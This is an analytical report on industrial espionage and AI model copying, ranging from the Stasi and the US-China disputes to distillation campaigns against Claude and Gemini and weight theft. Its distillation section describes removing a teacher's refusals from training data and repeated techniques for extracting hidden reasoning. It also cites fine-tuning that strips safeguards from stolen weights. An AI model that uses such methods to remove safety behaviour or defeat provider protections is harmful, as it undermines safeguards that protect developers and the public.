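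Glitz and Meyersson found that spying tended to replace East Germany's own research. Despite this, they consider the programme a success overall, since productivity rose more than it would have otherwise. The historian Kristie Macrakis calls it a failure, because secrecy hindered the openness that science needs and money went into stealing technology rather than developing it. Both judgements can be right, because spying could have raised productivity by 1989 while leaving East Germany less able to invent afterwards.

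East Germany stole Western technology without restraint until the state ceased to exist, and it had little reason to hold back. The West already restricted trade with the communist bloc through a committee called CoCom, and could not threaten to withhold goods it was not selling. When the embargo tightened in the 1980s, the Stasi collected more, going from about 6,700 items in 1979 to 15,658 in 1988. East Germany also had little to fear from being copied in return. Western services concentrated on its politics and army, and a Stasi general boasted that about 90 per cent of their sources in the country were double agents.

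Modern China differs from East Germany in ways that limit the comparison. Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* notes that East Germany had a planned economy, faced a far-reaching embargo and used spying methods that have since changed. It argues that how an economy turns stolen information into productivity may have changed less.

### The American case against China

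In March 2018 the US Trade Representative published the findings of an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. The Trade Representative accused the Chinese government of pressing foreign companies to hand over technology as a condition of entering the Chinese market, often through compulsory joint ventures, and of imposing licensing rules that favoured Chinese buyers of technology over foreign owners. The other accusations were that the government directed and financed purchases of American companies that had technology it wanted, and that it carried out or supported intrusions into companies' computer networks. Only the intrusions are theft in the ordinary sense. A company that shares its designs to get into a large market has agreed to the exchange, though perhaps on bad terms and under pressure.

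China rejected the findings. In a September 2018 white paper, it described technology transfers as voluntary contracts from which foreign companies had profited greatly, and denied that the government compelled them. It also challenged the tariffs the United States imposed after the findings, and a WTO panel ruled in 2020 that they broke trade rules. The panel did not clear China of the underlying accusations.

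China nevertheless changed its laws under the pressure. In 2019 it repealed the licensing provisions that the United States had challenged at the WTO and passed a foreign investment law that forbids officials to force technology transfers by administrative means. Foreign governments can check a published rule and complain if it isn't repealed, but hacking is much harder to check. In later reviews, the Trade Representative concluded that the hacking had continued, though this is again the accuser's own account.

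Kao and Tadepalli compiled 164 publicly disclosed incidents of economic espionage against American companies and tracked the companies' accounts before and after. Within five years of a successful theft, revenue and research spending were about 40 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. Companies showed no such decline when the thieves failed to pass anything on, which suggests that the theft itself caused it.

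China was the beneficiary country in 80 per cent of the incidents. That figure is based on cases that prosecutors brought or investigators published, and from 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran a programme, the China Initiative, to look for Chinese cases in particular. The "beneficiary country" label also includes cases whose descriptions mention no government. In one, a manager at an American sprinkler company's Chinese plant gave its pricing strategy to a local competitor. In another, a technical director at an American paint company downloaded secrets to take to the Shanghai office of a Japanese rival.

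China's gains are harder to find than America's losses. American exports in the targeted sectors fell by about 40 per cent over a decade. Chinese exports in those sectors rose, but they also rose in sectors where the espionage had failed. Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that successful theft increased China's share of world markets. Chinese companies may have gained at home, which export data would not show. If they did not, much of America's loss brought no equal benefit to China.

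### Washington's distinction between two kinds of spying

The United States could not ask China to stop all spying, because it did not intend to stop its own. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about American surveillance. Brazilian television used them to report that the NSA had targeted Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company. *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported in 2014 that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In 2015 Airbus announced a criminal complaint after German media reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service had helped the NSA spy on European companies.

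American officials replied that the purpose was different. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said that the United States collected economic and financial information but did not steal foreign companies' trade secrets on behalf of American companies. James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, had bluntly acknowledged in 2000 that the United States had spied on European companies, and said it did so because they paid bribes to win contracts. He said the government took the evidence to the country awarding the contract and told the American bidders nothing.

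No published document from the leaks showed the NSA giving Petrobras's or Huawei's secrets to an American competitor, so the distinction may well describe real policy. It also suits a country whose companies were ahead in most of the technologies concerned. China's state-run *Global Times* said the Snowden disclosures had shown American "hypocrisy and arrogance". Stealing secrets to help domestic companies was not confined to America's rivals. Kao and Tadepalli report that the 1996 American law against economic espionage was at first a response to concern about France.

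### The promise of September 2015

In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of China's People's Liberation Army with hacking American companies, the first time the United States had charged foreign government personnel with commercial cyber espionage. In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions on people and companies that stole trade secrets through hacking, and by August newspapers were reporting that his officials were preparing to use them against China. On 16 September, days before President Xi Jinping's state visit, Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

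The two presidents announced their agreement on 25 September. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), they agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and confidential business information, to give its companies a competitive advantage. The governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline. They did not agree on inspections or a penalty for breaking the promise.

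The word "knowingly" was open to dispute. At the joint news conference, Obama said Xi had told him he could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of 1.3 billion people (Obama administration, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). Obama accepted this but wanted China to act against private hackers when it learned of them. He kept the threat of sanctions and said the question was whether actions would follow the words. Xi said China strongly opposed the theft of commercial secrets and that nobody should politicise the issue.

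Nine months later the security company FireEye published the best available count of break-ins, *Redline Drawn* (2016), which examined 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. It identified 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, including 182 into American organisations' networks. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that the monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) cited security executives and government advisers who thought that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

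The promise alone is unlikely to explain the decline, because FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. There was a further drop just before Xi's visit, possibly to avoid embarrassment. If American pressure caused the decline, the indictment of May 2014 is a more likely cause than the agreement of September 2015, since the decline began within weeks of the indictment. The threat of sanctions may then have kept the numbers down. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, counted that threat among several causes that "all contributed to a positive result", according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*.

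Another explanation is Chinese domestic politics. Xi was centralising control of the armed forces and punishing officials who used state resources for private ends. An officer who hacked foreign companies for a paying client would have risked punishment whatever Washington did. At the end of 2015 Xi also moved military cyber operations into a new Strategic Support Force. On this view, Beijing was restraining its hackers for its own reasons, and it gave up little by making the promise because it was already abandoning the cruder kind of theft.

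Some of the decline may have come from better concealment. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, mostly among its own customers. The blog emptywheel pointed out that the report did not show where the decline had occurred, and that the numbers might rise as companies discovered break-ins from months or years earlier. The most recent months would be the most undercounted, and the report came out only weeks after May 2016. FireEye's graph also shows intrusions active in each month, so shorter break-ins would lower the line even if hackers broke in just as often.

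Still, concealment probably does not explain the whole fall. FireEye sold help to hacked companies, so it had no commercial interest in reporting a decline in hacking. It soon cut jobs and lowered its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*. The company said its emergency projects for clients were getting shorter and smaller, which suggests that the hacking itself had changed, not just the number of hacks FireEye counted.

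The theft continued. FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One group gathered files about navigation software at an American technology company. Others entered the networks of four companies in the semiconductor industry, though FireEye saw no data leave. One group attacked chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016 without changing its tools. FireEye doubted that the Chinese state directed all 72 groups to the same degree. It also acknowledged that navigation technology could be equally useful to an army or a manufacturer, so some of these thefts may not have broken the promise.

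Later American indictments suggest that the restraint was partial and short-lived. In November 2017 prosecutors charged three men from a security company in Guangzhou with hacking several businesses, including the navigation company Trimble, from which they allegedly stole designs in 2015 and 2016. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two men with a hacking campaign that reached dozens of companies through their IT service providers and continued into that year. The men allegedly worked with a regional bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The American and British governments said the campaign broke China's promises. China denied the charges, and no court has tested them because the defendants stayed out of reach of American authorities.

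The defendants in 2014 were soldiers, while the later indictment pointed to the civilian service. Military reform may have moved the work to a more careful agency, but the change is also consistent with the deal having broken down. By the end of 2018 the United States had put tariffs on a large share of Chinese exports, so China could expect less reward for keeping a promise about hacking. The public evidence is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

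### When restraint appeared and how far copying went

Restraint in the United States developed over about a century, as American inventors and authors gained a stake in the rules, and it lasted in patent and copyright law. China restrained its hacking within months of a specific threat, but if the indictments are right, that restraint had weakened within two to four years. The Soviet Union and East Germany, which had little to lose by copying, showed no such restraint.

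The 2015 promise probably helped a little. It defined what was prohibited, gave both governments a channel for complaints, and let Xi avoid sanctions without admitting anything. But nobody has shown that the promise restrained China independently of the threat of sanctions. A similar promise about AI models would be harder to check, since a single theft of weights could matter more than the dozens of intrusions FireEye counted each month.

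Copying helped all the followers somewhat, but none overtook the leader by copying alone. East Germany's records show the largest gains where its engineers were already close to the frontier. Chinese AI laboratories have strong researchers and are much closer to their American rivals than East German computer makers were to theirs. They could therefore make better use of stolen technology than the East German firms the Stasi supplied, but they also need it less.

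## Copying a model through its outputs

Distillation lets a lab learn a lot from a rival's model without taking any files, because the rival sells the model's answers to the public. Most recent American accusations against Chinese AI companies concern distillation rather than break-ins.

### How distillation works

In distillation, engineers call the source model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. Google researchers developed the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, as Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. The student originally learned from the probabilities the teacher gave every possible answer. Customers of commercial language models usually see only the text the models produce, so distillation now mostly means training the student on that text. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Google's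 Gemini Flash models, for example, are small, fast versions distilled from its larger ones.

The copier first chooses kinds of task that the teacher does much better than the copier's own model, since it has little reason to pay for answers that its model could already give. It needs thousands of varied tasks of each kind, which it can write itself, take from its customers or generate with the teacher. A program then sends the tasks to the teacher and saves the answers.

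Next the copier throws away bad examples. It can check mathematics against known solutions and run code to see whether it works. Essays and advice are harder to check, so the copier may use a model to grade them. The copier usually also removes the teacher's refusals so that the student doesn't learn to refuse.

The student then learns from the remaining examples by supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts its weights to make the teacher's answers more likely. For a task x and a teacher's answer made up of the words y₁ to yₙ, training reduces the quantity

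L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next word, given the task and the words before it. If p is 0.1, the word adds 2.3 to L. If training raises p to 0.5, the word adds only 0.7. After enough examples, the student tends to handle new tasks of the same kind much as the teacher would.

The teacher can also serve as a judge in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The student attempts a task several times, the teacher scores each attempt against a list of criteria, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This lets the student learn from its own mistakes, which the teacher might never make. Since recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, the student could become better than its judge at some tasks. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic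 accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of using its Claude model as a judge in this way.

The answers can be very cheap. To take invented figures, suppose a copier collects 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each, at $15 per million tokens. The bill would be $480,000, not counting the cost of sending the questions. That is far less than the tens of millions of dollars that RAND estimated for training a leading model in 2023. The copier still has to pay for its own base model and for the computing power to train it on the answers.

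### Why chains of thought are so valuable

The final answer to a hard problem doesn't show the student model how to reach it. The student can also learn from every word of the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. When the problem is a software bug, the answer may be a single line of code, but the chain of thought may record which files the model checked, which explanations it ruled out and how it tested the fix.

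Anthropic argues in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that copied reasoning also helps with tasks the copier never asked about, because a model uses its general reasoning ability in almost everything it does. This is plausible, since checking an intermediate result is as useful in chemistry as in programming. If so, an owner could not protect its model's skill in one subject from distillation just by withholding answers about that subject.

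Developers therefore often show customers only a summary of the reasoning. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The range of questions suggested the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning.

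Copiers can keep trying until something works. According to Anthropic, one laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Even a success rate of one in a thousand would have given it at least twelve techniques.

Some copiers collected explanations that Claude wrote after finishing an answer. These may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but they can still be good training material, just as a textbook solution can teach students without recording how its author first solved the problem.

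### What the student does not get

The student model keeps its own weights and architecture, and whatever it learned before distillation. Toner told the Senate that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training. But it mainly transfers behaviour on the kinds of task the copier chose, and the student may do much worse on others. Someone who stole the weights would get all the model's abilities, including those nobody had thought to ask about.

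The copier also does not get the system that trained the teacher model. Claude's answers do not reveal what data Anthropic used, how it arranged the stages of training or how it kept thousands of chips working together. But a copier can ask a strong model to help it build its own training system. Anthropic alleged that Alibaba used Claude to develop training environments and research model architecture, and that Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, used it to improve its training process. Any customer might buy this kind of engineering help, and it could benefit the copier long after it stopped distilling.

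The teacher's safeguards do not transfer reliably to the student. Some are outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests and staff who close abusive accounts. Others are the model's own refusals, which a student will not learn if the copier has removed them from the training data. In February 2026 Anthropic called distilled models "unlikely to retain those safeguards", and by September it was writing that the safeguards "do not transfer". The February wording is easier to defend, because a copier could leave some refusals in the data or add safeguards of its own.

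Anthropic also reported from its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. It has not published enough detail about the experiment for outsiders to judge the size of the effect, but the claim fits its argument about general reasoning. If it is right, a copier who wants only better office software could produce a model that also has more dangerous uses.

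A copier can also replace the teacher's values with its own. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that distillation can remove protections meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic said DeepSeek had asked Claude for versions of politically sensitive questions that would be safe under Chinese censorship. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to use them to train its own models to steer conversations away from forbidden topics.

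### The grey market

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A large grey market serves the many people in China who want to use it anyway. The best-known businesses in this market are transfer stations, proxy services that pass requests to a foreign model while hiding who sent them.

Uren describes other companies that supply the transfer stations. They register accounts in bulk, provide foreign phone numbers and accept Chinese forms of payment. Some forge identity documents, and some send agents to poorer countries to recruit real people for identity checks. Anthropic said that one proxy network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once across Anthropic's own service and outside cloud platforms. When Anthropic closed one account, another took its place.

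Chinese customers can pay resellers 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. Resellers save money by collecting the free credits that come with new accounts and by sharing one subscription among several customers. Anthropic says that the networks also use stolen credit cards and stolen access keys. Resellers also sell customers' conversations to AI companies, which helps keep prices down.

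Uren notes that some resellers may charge for a leading American model but secretly send the request to a cheaper one. A laboratory that buys the conversations as training data may then get some answers that are labelled as Claude's but come from a much weaker model.

Most of the grey market's customers may not be distilling anything. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used resold access to run fake profiles on dating apps. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the studio in two weeks, more than fifteen times the number of exchanges that Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek in February. Another reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used Claude to draft a grant application for virus research. A large volume of disguised traffic from China therefore does not by itself show that a laboratory is copying a model. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation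 of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, also cautions that a relay's presence does not prove that every customer is distilling.

A customer who only wants help with homework can unknowingly supply training data. Anthropic alleged that the Chinese company SenseTime bought conversations from data vendors, who had got them from applications and routing services that logged their users' exchanges. Anthropic also accused MiniMax of using a shell company to set up a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic inferred that MiniMax wanted the conversations for training, partly because the service left out MiniMax's own models.

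The September report also accuses Moonshot AI and DeepSeek of forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as the work of their own models. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot over ten days, sent through 5,380 accounts. These requests would have given the companies realistic tasks, good answers to show their customers and training material. Xiaomi allegedly answered customers with its own model, then replayed their sessions through Claude to produce training data.

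If these accounts are accurate, the customers lost control of their data. Anthropic says the forwarded requests included login details for a Russian government database and surveillance footage from a user it thought was probably linked to the Chinese army. China's security services are very unlikely to have approved a system that sent such material to an American company, so the episode looks more like companies pursuing their own interests than a carefully run state operation.

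### What the American companies report

Public accusations that DeepSeek had distilled American models began soon after it became famous. Rumours circulated after it released its V3 model in December 2024 and grew stronger after R1, a version trained to reason at length, came out in January 2025. OpenAI declined to give Fortune (2025) details of its evidence. In a letter to a House of Representatives committee in February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. It also said it had detected new methods designed to get around its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

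Google published its findings the same day. Unlike the other accusers, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the copiers as private companies and researchers "all over the world". During 2025, it saw no direct attacks on Google's frontier models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. Distillation is evidently practiced outside China too, and a company can do it without a government's help.

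Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. The June figures come from a letter to two senators, which Freifeld reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

| Anthropic's disclosure | Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
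| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
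| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |

The February total was over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. The September report accused seven companies, including SenseTime and MiniMax, for which it gave no totals. The June and September figures for Alibaba cover some of the same weeks, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

The June letter implies an average of about 640,000 exchanges a day for Alibaba, while the September report implies about 1.6 million a day, with a peak of nearly 3 million. DeepSeek's September figure averages more than 860,000 a day, Zhipu's 200,000 and Xiaomi's 20,000. These averages may reflect how much Anthropic detected as well as how much the companies took.

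The counts do not measure how much training data each company obtained. One exchange might be a one-word verdict on a student's answer or a long programming session. Zhipu allegedly used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Some exchanges were requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded to serve customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these. A company copying a model also discards many answers before training.

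Outsiders cannot check the totals, because only Anthropic has the records. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter, since it competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter export controls. But it has explained some of its reasoning. In February it said it had linked accounts to laboratories through network addresses, technical information attached to requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic would risk serious embarrassment if a named company could show that these specific claims were false. OpenAI's separate complaint about DeepSeek makes it more likely that substantial unauthorized distillation took place, though it does not confirm Anthropic's numbers.

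The February report also says that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and said the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans.

Public exposure does not seem to have stopped the companies Anthropic named in February. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all appear again in the September report, and the volumes Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek and Moonshot had grown greatly.

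### Testing the agencies' advisory

In their advisory of 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that the six companies they named had taken billions of words and word-parts from American models since at least late 2024. They listed the models that several of the companies had allegedly copied and described how requests travelled through cloud providers, resellers and transfer stations. When an American company blocked one route, the copiers' software could automatically switch to another.

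An official advisory carries more weight than a competitor's complaint, because the agencies can draw on secret intelligence and on evidence from several companies. But readers cannot see that evidence, and some of the details are hard to reconcile with the public record.

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, in August and September 2025. At most three of the twelve existed when DeepSeek released the first version of R1, so it cannot have used the others to train the versions that made it famous.

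The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated V3 several times in 2025, and it could have trained V3.2, released that December, on GPT-5's outputs. This explanation fits R1 less well, because its last update came out in May 2025. Mahmood (2026) cites a version of the R1 paper dated January 2026, but that is a revision of the paper rather than a new model. Or the agencies may have used "R1 and V3" as a loose name for DeepSeek's work and given the wrong end date. That mistake would be fairly minor in a general warning, but it matters for judging whether distillation produced the breakthrough of January 2025.

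The agencies' claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3 raises a similar difficulty. They wrote that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. Freifeld reported that on 12 June the Commerce Department restricted the model and Anthropic disabled it worldwide. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the restrictions were over, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Moonshot would have had a few days in June and about two weeks in July to collect the data and train K3 on it.

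This is possible because fine-tuning comes late in a model's development and a copier can collect millions of answers in days. But Fable's answers would have had little time to shape most of K3. Anthropic also said that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and it described Zhipu trying to copy Fable's cyber skills and giving up. If Zhipu's attempt was that one case, Anthropic's account does not support the agencies' claim about Moonshot. The agencies could have had other evidence, perhaps from resold conversations.

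The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to download, so Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without a disguised account. The advisory would be more convincing if it separated permitted uses from campaigns that relied on deception.

The agencies' most important claim is that distillation is the "core" of the companies' strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies valued the data, but it doesn't show how much worse their models would have been without it. A company might make millions of cheap requests for a modest improvement. Toner, judging from public information, thought distillation was unlikely to be even the main factor in the companies' progress.

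The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it left out the cost of data acquired through distillation. The figure is a poor measure of what the model cost to create, since DeepSeek said in its paper that it covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. Those exclusions alone could make the full cost much higher, while the calculation above suggests that the price of the answers might add little.

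The agencies claimed only that the Chinese government probably knew of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that knowing of them doesn't mean directing them. Chinese officials could have learned of the campaigns from Anthropic's announcements. The published evidence is much stronger for accusing companies than for accusing Beijing of ordering the copying.

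### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce denies that the accusations have any factual basis and also defends distillation as something everybody does, two positions that are hard to reconcile. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), it called distillation a neutral technique through which models learn from one another. It accused the United States of using national security to protect the interests of a few companies, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

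The American companies agree that distillation is common practice and complain only about copying without permission. In its statement, the ministry did not address the false accounts, but it called the broad geographical restrictions in American companies' terms unfair. Under those restrictions, a Chinese laboratory has no honest way to buy access to Claude, though even a permitted customer may not use Claude to build a competitor without Anthropic's consent.

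The ministry cited American companies' own research reports as evidence that they distil Chinese models too, but it named none of them. It had also said in July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), that many American companies used Chinese models in this way. American developers probably do, because many of the best Chinese models are free to download and their outputs are easy to collect. But DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows others to distil it, so an American company that does so under that licence is not doing what Anthropic accuses Alibaba of doing. The ministry would have a much stronger case if it could show American companies breaking the terms of a Chinese model.

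The ministry made a better argument in its July statement, pointing out that Chinese models sometimes appear very soon after the American models they supposedly copy, and that some already lead the world in certain respects. A short interval does limit how much a new model can draw from a particular teacher model, as with K3 and Fable 5. It does not rule out distillation, because a copier can train on the outputs of older models for months and add outputs from the newest one at the end.

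In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they had trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledged that some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 could have learned indirectly. Nobody could entirely prevent this kind of accidental distillation, since people post chatbots' answers on the internet. It would explain some resemblance between the models, but not the organised campaigns that OpenAI and Anthropic say they detected later.

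### How much distillation helps

The best way to measure how much distillation contributes would be to train the same model with and without a rival's answers. The accused companies could do this, but they have no reason to publish the result. Outsiders have to rely on experiments with other models, the companies' own claims and the timing of China's progress.

The R1 paper includes one such experiment, with DeepSeek's own model as the teacher. The researchers trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. One learned by practice, through large-scale reinforcement learning, and solved 47.0 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. The other learned from about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 and solved 72.6 per cent.

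The experiment also shows how few examples a copier may need. Anthropic attributed more exchanges than that, even in a single week, to each of the three largest campaigns in its September report. If the answers were suitable for training, the alleged campaigns were easily large enough to matter. Anthropic also found in its own research that fewer exchanges than the companies had taken could significantly improve a model's programming and reasoning, though critics cannot check this finding as they can check a published experiment.

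A small model can learn a lot from a much larger one, but a Chinese laboratory that distils Claude into its own best model starts with a stronger student, which may learn less from each answer. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that distillation was economical and effective, but that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation is probably most useful to a company that already has a good model but is behind in a particular skill, such as using software tools.

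Benchmarks may exaggerate the benefit of distillation. According to ASIS International, the White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled products appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. A student model can do well on the kinds of problem that benchmarks contain and still be weaker than the original at unfamiliar work. Just Security acknowledges that the improvement from any one campaign is hard for outsiders to measure and probably varies between skills and laboratories.

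SCSP warns that the narrowing of the gap between American and Chinese models does not settle the question either, because benchmark results cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering. It presents approximate scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. The best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023 and by only about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out. By November 2025 the lead had grown to about 9 points.

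The timing also doesn't fit a simple story in which Chinese models caught up because their developers copied American answers. The agencies traced the campaigns back to late 2024. Most of the narrowing had probably already happened by then, and the gap then widened during a year when the companies were allegedly distilling on a large scale. Earlier distillation may have escaped notice, and the gap might have widened even more without the later campaigns. By 2026 the gap was narrower again, with Claude Fable 5 at 163 points and Kimi K3 at 158. Distillation may well have helped Moonshot get that close, but a company able to train K3 already had most of the necessary skills.

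## Stealing weights and know-how

Distillation gives a rival only a model's answers, which the owner sells. To get the weights or the training code, the rival has to break into the developer's systems or find someone inside who will take them. American politicians often call both kinds of copying theft, although they give the rival very different things. House Republicans named their 2026 bill against distillation the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

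### What a thief gets and still lacks

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once, and the owner cannot cut off the thief's access or see how the model is used. The thief also escapes any filters on the owner's servers and can retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) showed that this could be done to a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. Retraining a frontier model would cost more, but still very little compared with creating one.

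Stolen weights also make distillation easier. The thief can read the model's full chain of thought and the probability it gives to every possible next word, neither of which customers usually see. A laboratory could train its own model on them and then deny having had the original.

Stolen weights do not include the developer's training methods or data. The thief can adjust the model and add skills to it, but needs know-how and a great many chips to build a successor.

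A state that steals know-how gets better methods but no new model to run. If algorithms still improve at the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, methods eight months ahead of its own would halve the computing power it needs for a given level of performance. For a state short of chips, that would be like doubling its training chips. The gain from a real theft would probably be smaller, because the state would get only some of the methods and its engineers would have to make them work on different equipment.

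| | Stolen weights | Stolen know-how | Distilled outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the copier gets | The complete model | Ways to train better models | Examples of the skills it chose to copy |
| What it still lacks | The methods and data behind the model | A trained model | The weights, the training methods and many of the skills |
| Why it needs chips | To run the model | To train new models | To train and run its own model |
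| What the owner might notice | A very large transfer of data | Perhaps nothing, if an engineer remembers the idea | Unusual patterns of use |
| When the advantage ends | When an equally good model is available lawfully | When the copier would have found the same methods itself | When the owner releases something better |

### Ways in

Insiders already have access to much of a developer's code and models, and one who steals them may look like any other employee doing research.

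Hackers can also enter a company's network from outside. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI told its staff but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

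A developer's suppliers and cloud hosts can also hold valuable files, and they may be easier to break into than the developer's own network. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026). In the first, hackers used the company's internal credentials to get into customers' accounts, and in some cases reached datasets and partly built models. In the second, they broke into an outside cloud provider that hosts the company's servers and gained access to tens of thousands of files. Investigators have not publicly identified the hackers behind the second attack, and neither breach is known to have exposed a frontier model's weights.

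A rival can also recruit or coerce staff. Recruitment may start with an ordinary job offer, and the new employer may learn a great deal without asking for any documents. Coercion is harder for a company to spot. A government could threaten an employee's relatives, or the employee's business at home. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support state intelligence work, though we can't tell from the law how often officials make such demands of engineers abroad. Nationality is a poor guide to who will steal. The Wire China, a business magazine, notes that most China Initiative prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin failed.

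### The Linwei Ding case

The best public record of AI know-how leaving an American company comes from the trial of Linwei Ding. Google hired him in 2019 as a software engineer to work on its AI data centres. He copied documents about how those data centres worked, and the charges did not concern model weights.

According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trade secrets covered Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its systems built from graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

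Ding pasted text and screenshots from internal pages into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this from May 2022 until spring 2023. The reported totals vary because prosecutors kept finding more and counted different things. They cited more than 500 files in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in a second in February 2025. By June 2026 they counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, as reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. They claimed that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

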